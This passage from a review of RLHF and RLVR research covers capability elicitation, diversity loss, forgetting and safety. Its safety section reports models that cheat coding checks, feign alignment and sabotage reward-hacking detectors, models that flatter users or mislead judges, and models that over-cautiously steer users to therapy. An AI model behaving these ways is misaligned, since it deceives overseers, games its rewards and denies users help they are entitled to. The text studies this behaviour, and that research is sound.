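The way these algorithms learn is part of the explanation. GRPO, which Yue and colleagues used in most of their experiments, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem. If all the answers are wrong, the comparison gives no signal. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all of eight attempts about 92% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning, and argues that training needs some outside structure,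 such as a curriculum, to get past this.

Training also makes answers less varied, so a rare solution can become harder to find. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's, but this recovered only part of the loss. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek R1 beat its base model at every k they tested. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of abilities.

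A smaller RLVR study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The pre-training-run version of the model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts. In another experiment, the researchers resumed training after progress appeared to have stopped, and 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. They suggest that longer training can add modest reasoning improvements, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether training added abilities or brought out more of the existing ones.

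### Starting reinforcement learning earlier

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that the narrowing comes from doing SFT before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained the copies on math problems with RLVR alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RLVR.

RLVR alone raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to 18% on a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, and it also raised pass@32. In the standard pipeline, SFT greatly raised pass@32, and RLVR then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already trained the model on solutions to the training questions, so RLVR mainly refined what the model had learned.

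This result shows that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model, but not that SFT is the main cause of narrowing. The mathematics models in Yue's study also went straight from pretraining to RLVR, yet they fell behind their base models at large k. Yue and colleagues took up to 1,024 samples per problem, while Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, so the base model in Bansal's study might also have caught up given more attempts. After 10 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR alone and the standard pipeline reached about the same pass@32.

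Pretraining still mattered a lot. On the harder MATH problems, RLVR alone did worse than SFT followed by RLVR. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to pretraining narrowed the gap, but making the model four times larger did not. Results for some early copies also depended on the random seed. The main figures for those copies come from successful runs, and pass@32 fell in one unsuccessful run.

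In Bansal's experiments, RLVR left scores on six tests outside mathematics almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4–8 points on average. InstructGPT's losses on SQuAD and translation, by contrast, came mostly from reinforcement learning on human preferences. RLVR may have done less damage because a mathematics checker rewards one narrow kind of result, whereas a preference model rewards a general style of answering. But the models and tests also differed, so Bansal's result doesn't show that RLHF leaves other abilities intact.

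### When training might go beyond the base model

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may reconcile the conflicting RLVR results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's competence. The base model could already solve well-covered tasks given enough attempts, and problems far beyond its competence produced no correct answers to reinforce. This would explain why studies using ordinary mathematics and coding tests often find that RL does little to expand the range of problems a model can solve.

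*KARL* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning taught its model something new. Its evidence is that, after three rounds of training, the model's best of two attempts scored higher than the base model's best of 16. But in the worked example above, one attempt by the trained model matched about 27 by the base model, even though training had added no new answers. The *KARL* result is therefore compatible with elicitation.

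*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines capability expansion in the strictest way, as solving at least one problem that the base model can't solve with unlimited attempts. That test is impossible to run, and hardly anything would pass it, because language models give almost any answer some tiny probability. It is more useful to ask whether the base model can solve the problem within a practical number of attempts.

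### How far the RLVR results apply to RLHF

Only one of the main experiments above, the comparison with Llama-2-chat, examined a model trained on human preferences, and that model had also been through SFT. LIMA was trained on demonstrations, and people judged its answers. In the experiments by Yue, Zhang and Bansal and their colleagues, the rewards came from checking answers.

The reweighting argument applies to both RLHF and RLVR because their objectives differ only in the source of the reward, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. But the gains may differ greatly in size, because a preference model often can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers when they are difficult. If it scores both the same, the model in the worked example stays at 5%.

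RLHF may also give a model less chance to find rare answers. InstructGPT generated eight answers per training problem, while Yue's longest run in the table generated about 230 (450 steps, each with 128 prompts and eight answers per prompt). Even that run showed no gain at pass@256.

RLHF could have one advantage over training with a checker when it comes to reaching new answers. A checker gives eight wrong attempts the same reward, but a reward model can score one of them higher and so guide the policy towards a better answer. Christiano's team used human feedback in this way to teach a simulated robot with no pretrained skill to do backflips. Human feedback can therefore teach a new ability, at least where people can easily see progress and the agent can practise a great deal.

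There is little direct evidence on pass@k after preference training. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports good pass@k results from a version of DPO designed to keep answers more varied. This suggests that preference training need not badly reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show that RLHF adds abilities.

### Why elicitation matters in practice

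Most users read only one answer. Generating 27 takes about 27 times as much computing, and somebody still has to find the right one. That is easy for code with a good set of tests, but a person asking for legal advice may be unable to tell which answer is correct. For that person, a model that is right 74% of the time is far more useful than one that is right 5% of the time, even if both could eventually produce the correct answer.

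The difference grows on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step has the same independent chance of success, and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 61% of the time.

Eliciting an existing ability at each step can look like adding a new ability on the whole task. If a base model succeeds at each step of a ten-step task 5% of the time, it completes the task about once in 10 trillion attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 74%, the model completes the task about 5% of the time. In a pass@k test with any practical number of samples, the trained model would appear to solve a problem that the base model could not.

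## Does a model trained with RLHF learn its next task faster?

None of the experiments described below settles this question, because none takes the same model with and without RLHF, trains both versions on a new task and compares how many examples each needs. The experiments suggest that RLHF gives a model a better start on many tasks, much as a few worked examples would, but they give little reason to think that the model then improves faster. RLHF also makes answers less varied, which could slow later reinforcement learning.

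### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, RLHF raised the larger models' average score only when the prompt had no worked examples. This suggests that RLHF replaces the examples rather than helping the model learn from them. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, three examples in the prompt likewise took the place of SFT and RLHF.

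In these cases, the examples mostly show the model which of its abilities to use. Other examples contain information the model couldn't have had, such as a few of someone's emails that show how that person writes. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call the ability to use such information in-context steerability. They tested it in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The tasks included predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones.

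Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what chat models train on. On eight tests of general ability, also with examples in the prompt, accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in 2. The instruction-tuned models could still use examples to draw on what they already knew, but many had become worse at learning something new from them.

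The instruction-tuned versions had been through all of their developers' post-training, so this result can't be attributed to RLHF alone. Sorensen's team also averaged each score over prompts with different numbers of examples, which combines how well a model does at the start with how quickly it improves.

Overconfidence probably caused part of the damage. On the survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the person's actual answer, so the typical p fell from about 22% to under 2%. The model picked the person's answer almost as often as before, but when it picked a different one, it gave the person's answer almost no probability.

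Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for a few examples to override. Suppose a user wants terse emails, and each sample email triples the odds the model assigns to a terse style over a chatty one. If the odds start even, two samples bring them to 9 to 1. If preference training has first moved the odds to 12 to 1 in favour of chatty emails, as even a small difference in reward can do, the model still learns as much from each sample but needs five to pass 9 to 1.

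Further training can also improve steerability. Sorensen's team fine-tuned the pretrained models on many tasks to predict each output in a series from the previous ones. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, the fine-tuned models had a lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons, though accuracy improved in only 3 and fell in 2. The effect of post-training on in-context learning therefore seems to depend on the training objective.

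### Keeping old abilities while learning new ones

Training a model on a new task can damage its performance on old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes much less of this forgetting than SFT. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. The reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while the SFT models often lost a lot. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so these results are about RLVR and not human feedback.

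Their explanation starts from the fact that most tasks have many correct solutions. Suppose a model is shown a picture of an even digit and can answer correctly with any even digit. It starts with a probability of 40% on "4", 10% on "8" and 50% on odd digits. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, which in the ideal case doubles both correct probabilities, to 80% and 20%. The KL divergence from the original model is then log 2, or about 0.69. SFT on examples where the answer is always "8" also makes the model fully correct, but moves it much further from the original, to a divergence of log 10, or about 2.30.

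The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. A curve fitted to the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment based on this digit task, and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose labels for the digit task that kept the divergence as small as possible, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

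Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether the advantage comes from learning on the model's own answers or from learning what to avoid. An algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers, preserved them about as well as SFT. PPO-based RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, so it should preserve more of a model's abilities than standard DPO does.

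InstructGPT doesn't fit that prediction well. It lost 14 points on SQuAD during reinforcement learning, even though it learned from its own answers and had a KL penalty. One possible reason is that a success-or-failure reward stops changing the policy once every answer is correct, while a reward model can nearly always score some other answer a little higher, so the policy keeps changing. In any case, *RL's Razor* measured how much models forgot, not how many examples they needed to learn a task. A model that keeps more of its abilities may have more to build on when it learns its next task, but the study didn't train the models on a further task.

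### Why a higher score can be a worse starting point

A model that outscores another after one stage of training can end up worse after the next. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, first with SFT and then with RLVR, varying the SFT data and the number of passes over it. In one set of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

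Repeating the same SFT data often raised the score after SFT but reduced how much RLVR then improved it. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score after SFT kept improving for up to four passes over the data, but its final score after RLVR stopped improving after two. A Qwen model scored far higher after SFT than before it, but its final score fell as the amount of SFT grew. SFT on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly, but led to clearly worse final results than SFT on a random selection.

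Pass@64 after SFT predicted the final score much better. Across different SFT datasets, its rank correlation with the final score was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the ordinary score.

For example, suppose one model solves half of a set of problems 80% of the time and never solves the rest, so it scores 40%. Another solves every problem 20% of the time, so it scores 20%. With eight attempts per problem, the second model finds at least one correct answer about 83% of the time, so RLVR can reinforce correct answers on every problem and could eventually raise the model's score towards 100%. The first model produces no correct answers to reinforce on half of the problems, so its score may stall near 50%.

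RLHF could therefore leave a model worse prepared for RLVR if it raises the model's ordinary score but lowers its pass@64. Kang and colleagues didn't test this. Their first stage was SFT, all the tasks were mathematical, and they name DPO among the methods that need further study.

Developers have also acted on the opposite expectation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a recipe that puts RLHF before several stages of RLVR. It argues that RLHF makes answers less wordy and repetitive, which improves reasoning when answer length is limited, for example to 64,000 tokens. This is plausible, since a model that runs out of space before it answers usually earns no reward. But the benefit depends on the reward model, because RLHF has often made answers longer. Chang's team at Amazon put RLHF last instead.

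### Less variety, less to explore

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so a model whose answers have become less varied may have less to learn from on a new task. This loss of variety should matter less for later SFT, where the training examples supply the answers.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this narrowing with human preference labels. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models to summarise Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Early tests on instruction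 following also showed no meaningful difference, possibly because the measures suit short outputs better than long ones.

The RLHF model was still better at handling unfamiliar inputs. GPT-4 judged its summaries to be better than the SFT model's for both Reddit posts and news articles, although it had trained only on Reddit posts. Both models got worse by about the same amount on the news articles. In another project, models trained with RLHF lost less of their performance on instructions with several connected steps than models without it. So RLHF can raise a model's starting score on a new kind of input while reducing the variety of outputs that later reinforcement learning would draw on.

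Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty weights from 0.01 to 1.0 and found that higher weights made the summaries less varied and generally worse, even though a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports more success at increasing variety by adding a reward that encourages the policy to try different tokens in the same context. The resulting models gave more varied answers than ordinary RLHF models of similar quality, so at least some of the narrowing seems avoidable.

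In newer models, SFT can narrow answers more than preference training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how different in meaning 16 answers to the same prompt were, on average across 15 tasks, at each stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Version | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
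|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Direct-answer version | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RLVR straight from the base model | – | – | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed much more diversity from the direct-answer version, which was still the more diverse one when DPO began. None of these stages was classic RLHF, so the table can't show how much human feedback would reduce diversity in a current training recipe.

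Some of the lost variety was also in wrong answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the loss of diversity among correct answers was only 38% as large as the loss among all answers, so most of the loss came from producing fewer wrong programs. On a test of instruction following, it was 83% as large. On GSM8K, every version still solved 94–97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so less variety had not prevented them from finding solutions.

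The narrowing of a model's answers matters most for learning the next task if it spreads beyond the problems the model has trained on. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that it does under RLVR. As a model concentrated on a few answers to questions it had solved, its answers to unsolved questions also became less varied than the base model's, which left fewer candidate answers for training to discover. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the randomness of a model's answers fell continuously during RLHF and suggests that this may make the model less adaptable. The evidence for reduced adaptability is weaker, because a fall in randomness doesn't by itself show that a model learns a new task more slowly.

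### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would start with three copies of one SFT model. Researchers would train the first with RLHF on human preference labels, leave the second unchanged, and give the third equally long reinforcement learning with a reward that contains no preferences, such as one based only on length. Without the third copy, an effect of reinforcement learning in general could be mistaken for an effect of human feedback.

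They would then train all three copies on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of several new tasks, preferably ones unlike anything in the earlier training, such as sorting documents by an invented rule or programming with a newly written software library. Each copy would need its own tuned learning rate, since a rate that suits one could work badly for another. Where a program can check the answers, the researchers should repeat the test with RLVR instead of SFT, because a loss of variety should do the most harm there.

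The learning curves would show how many examples each copy needs to reach a given score. Suppose the copy without RLHF reaches three scores after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The RLHF copy might follow one of these hypothetical patterns:

| Effect of RLHF | Examples needed for the low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the first 50 examples | 50 | 950 | 9,950 |
| Doubles the speed of learning | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
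| Helps at first, then gets in the way | 50 | 1,500 | Not reached |

With 100 examples or fewer, all three patterns look like faster learning. They can be told apart only with more data, so the test needs a wide range of training sizes. The researchers should also record each copy's score before training, with worked examples in the prompt, so that a better grasp of the answer format isn't mistaken for faster learning. Measuring pass@64 before training as well would show whether it predicts later learning as accurately for RLHF models as it did for SFT models.

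The supervised half would be feasible for a small model. With ten tasks and five repeats of each run, it would take 600 runs and about 1.7 million training examples, not counting any tuning. The SFT stage of the direct-answer Olmo 3 model alone used about 2.2 million examples. Repeating the RLHF stage several times would take more compute, but a single run could be unusually good or bad.

Researchers could run a partial version of this experiment on the Olmo 3 models, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. They could compare how quickly the copies from before and after DPO, the preference-training stage, learn a new task. Testing the effect of human feedback would still require a new RLHF stage with labels from people.

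## Does RLHF make models safer?

RLHF usually makes a chat model safer on requests like those its labellers judged. The benefit is less reliable when people can't easily check an answer, or when the model works on tasks unlike its training conversations. Training a model to win approval also creates a risk, because people sometimes approve of answers that are false or bad for them.

### Invented facts and toxic text in InstructGPT

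Ouyang and colleagues measured how often models made up information when a customer's prompt supplied everything needed, such as a request to summarise a text. InstructGPT added information that wasn't in the prompt 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers could check such answers against the prompt, which probably helped.

The results for toxicity were more mixed. The researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings for models to continue, and scored the continuations with an automatic classifier. Labellers also rated continuations of 1,729 of the prompts. With an instruction to write respectfully, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. With an instruction to write toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

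RLHF seems to have mostly made OpenAI's model better at following instructions. This helps a developer who adds an instruction to be respectful to every prompt, but also a user who wants abusive text. The result isn't surprising, because OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first when they judged the training data.

InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two tests of social stereotypes, and instructing it to be respectful increased its measured bias. These tests compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences. With the instruction, the model favored one sentence of a pair more strongly, whether or not that sentence fit a stereotype.

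InstructGPT also sometimes produced answers that treated false premises as true. The researchers asked both GPT-3 and InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced obvious nonsense about the flavour of enlightenment. InstructGPT's answer was that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, with the caveat that no hard scientific evidence supported the theories. The researchers attributed the problem to a shortage of training prompts with false premises and thought that collecting more would greatly reduce it.

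### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to get the model to be abusive or to help with something like a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of two answers.

Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. The researchers trained reward models on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other, so a model trained only on helpfulness data tended to score the more harmful answer higher. Training on a mixture largely solved this, especially for large models. Policies trained with both kinds of feedback were very helpful and far harder to provoke into harmful answers than policies trained only for helpfulness.

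Earlier in the project, many of the trained models had become too cautious, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, because a model can score very well on harmlessness just by refusing, which is easier to learn than giving useful help.

The way Anthropic collected the data made this worse. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful answer, so the model learned what to avoid but not how to reply well to a harmful request, which might mean explaining the danger and trying to talk the user out of it. Including more helpfulness prompts in the reinforcement-learning step partly fixed the problem, and the researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future.

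RLHF also made Anthropic's large models more truthful on TruthfulQA. But Bai's team did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest, because many sources of truth don't depend on human judgement.

### How too much training against a reward model backfires

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them, trained policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' outputs.

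The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. A simple formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The starting policy's score is set to zero. The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b, so the score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It returns to zero where log d = a/b, when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. Since KL divergence is d squared, the policy scores worse than it did before training once its KL divergence exceeds about 7.4 times the value at the peak.

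If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and falls back to its starting level at about 148. A developer who watches only the proxy score sees steady progress throughout.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao's team found no simple formula for the effect of more data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) lists this as a gap in the team's work. More comparisons should help, but a developer can't calculate from these results how much further they would allow training to go.

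In Gao's experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The fall in the true score suggests that the reward model makes systematic errors, which training exploits. Random errors could not easily explain it. If the proxy score were the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, about half of each gain in the proxy score would still be real. Such noise would make training less efficient, but it wouldn't make the policy worse.

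The gold model is only a model, but similar problems appear with human data. In the summarisation project described earlier, labellers eventually liked the summaries less as the reward model's score rose. Bai's team split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policies gave higher scores than the other.

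Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Flattering the user

New human labels can reveal over-optimisation if people dislike the resulting answers, but they are less useful if people like the answers for bad reasons. A common example is sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

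In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants for sycophancy, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) summarises as matching the user's views, changing factual answers under the user's influence, and repeating the user's mistakes. They also found a likely cause in human preference data, where people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

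In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in standard evaluations and a trial with users, although some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off.

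But sycophancy has other sources besides RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews conflicting results. A 2022 study found that large base models already agreed with a user's stated opinion and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this. Later studies traced sycophancy to pretraining, instruction tuning or preference training.

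Yao's team argue that some of the disagreement comes from counting only how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, so the correct answer leads by ln(80/10), or about 2.1. If a user's wrong suggestion reduces this lead by 1.5, the model keeps its answer. Another model might start at 50% and 30%, a lead of only about 0.5, and the same reduction would change its answer. The second model looks more sycophantic only because it was less certain to begin with.

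The researchers used multiple-choice questions to measure the initial lead and the effect of a suggestion in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In every base model, a claim placed before the question already affected the answer, and a professor's claim had more influence than one from an unreliable source.

When researchers replied to a model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models largely kept their answers. Every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even when both had been equally certain. When the reply named an alternative, most of the further-trained models gave up answers they had been confident in nearly as often as ones they had been unsure of, which suggests that they were complying rather than reconsidering.

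Two of the tested versions had been through only SFT, so preference training can't be the sole cause of this behaviour. The preference stages in those model families also used DPO, and the study didn't isolate the effect of classic RLHF.

Other 2026 results offer little evidence that the problem has gone away. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a study in which AI systems approved of users' actions in personal situations more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found that larger Qwen 3 models were less sycophantic than smaller ones on medical questions, whereas early studies found that sycophancy grew with size.

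Telling a model not to flatter is an unreliable way to reduce sycophancy. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found in *SWAY* that this instruction reduced sycophancy moderately in six models and could backfire. Asking a model to consider how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to near zero, and the model still responded to real evidence.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

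*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become worse at spotting a model's mistakes after it has been trained to win human approval. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with a reward model based on general chatbot preferences. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story.

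In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to check each program written by another 7-billion-parameter model. During training, this model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this reward to imitate the quick checks that people run, but it is an automatically checked reward (RLVR), not human feedback.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
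|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests (RLVR) | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about the stories, and they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. The judges put in at least as much effort as before. Models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong.

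However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) identified serious faults in the story experiment. The training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500, which removed the information needed to answer in about 86–88% of examples, according to a check with GPT-4o. Neither reward model was given the story, so neither could recognise a correct answer. Since the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer either, training could reward little except sounding plausible.

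The reviewers reran the general-preference version with full stories, a newer Llama model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, though even with the text missing, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose.

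Wen's judges had the full story and still accepted many more wrong answers after training. The reviewers didn't repeat the human study or the version based on judgements of arguments, so the review doesn't rule out that the judges were sometimes misled. The reviewers also accept that optimising for feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. But the original experiment is weak evidence about how often it happens in ordinary RLHF. It better supports the narrower conclusion that if a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training for approval can make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

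### Safe in chat, unsafe in agentic tasks

RLHF can also succeed in the conversations it covers without changing behaviour elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) showed this. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic used in production. Automatic checks determined the rewards in this stage (RLVR), and the model learned to earn them by cheating.

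Its misbehaviour then spread to situations unrelated to those rewards. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and sometimes pretended to be aligned. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The researchers next applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested the model only in conversation could have wrongly concluded that RLHF had fixed the problem.

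Using more varied situations in the RLHF stage did work, so the failure came at least partly from the choice of RLHF prompts. But developers have to anticipate which situations matter, and this becomes harder as models take on a wider range of work. Preventing the cheating also worked, as did telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, which stopped the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour.

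### Faults that engineering can fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the method's problems into those that better RLHF could address and those that need something besides RLHF. It describes the boundary as soft.

One fixable problem is that evaluators may not see everything that matters. In an earlier robotics experiment, people judged flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of grasping it. The rerun of Wen's experiment is evidence that the problem can be fixed, because accuracy rose sharply once the policy and reward model were given the full text of the story.

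Casper's team also treat careless labelling, malicious labellers, loss of variety and pandering to evaluators' biases as fixable. The experiments described earlier partly support this for variety, since adding a reward for trying different tokens recovered some of it. Later results on pandering are less clear. Targeted training and prompts can reduce sycophancy, but every further-trained model in Yao's study still gave way to a user's objection more often than its base model did.

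The first inherent problem is that people can't judge some tasks well even with enough time. Casper's team cite a study in which people with unlimited time to check summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. Paying labellers more or giving them clearer instructions may help, but a reward model trained on their judgements will still reward errors they don't notice. People can also be misled, so training can favour persuasive mistakes. The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is stronger evidence for this concern than Wen's disputed experiment, although it involved ratings from users rather than instructed labellers.

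Comparisons can also lose information about how good an answer is. Suppose an evaluator always scores answer A at 1. Answer B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise scores it at 0. B's average score is 4, yet the evaluator prefers A in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model will learn to favour A.

A similar problem arises when people disagree. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer one answer to a political question and 40% prefer another. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With InstructGPT's KL weight of 0.02, the ideal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the majority's answer by e^20.3, or more than 600 million, so the minority's answer would practically disappear. A higher KL weight would reduce this effect, but a single reward score still treats the disagreement as noise.

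Casper and colleagues also consider it an inherent risk of RLHF that a policy may behave badly in new situations even when its training rewards were correct. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, RLHF on chat prompts left the agentic misbehaviour in place, which supports their concern. But RLHF on more varied prompts reduced it, so the line between inherent and fixable problems is not sharp. No set of prompts can cover every future situation, so Casper's team recommend combining RLHF with other safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

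### What developers claim for feedback training

Recent documents from AI labs credit training with specific safety improvements, but usually don't show how much human feedback contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) also notes this change. On OpenAI's own test, where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. This suggests developers can train against a known fault once they measure it. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward.

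Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists human feedback alongside other methods of making the models helpful, honest and harmless, such as training on written principles and training selected character traits. The broad improvements in OpenAI's 2026 experiment with 5% alignment data are easier to trace to one training change, but they are only indirect evidence about human feedback.

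## Did RLHF speed up AI development?

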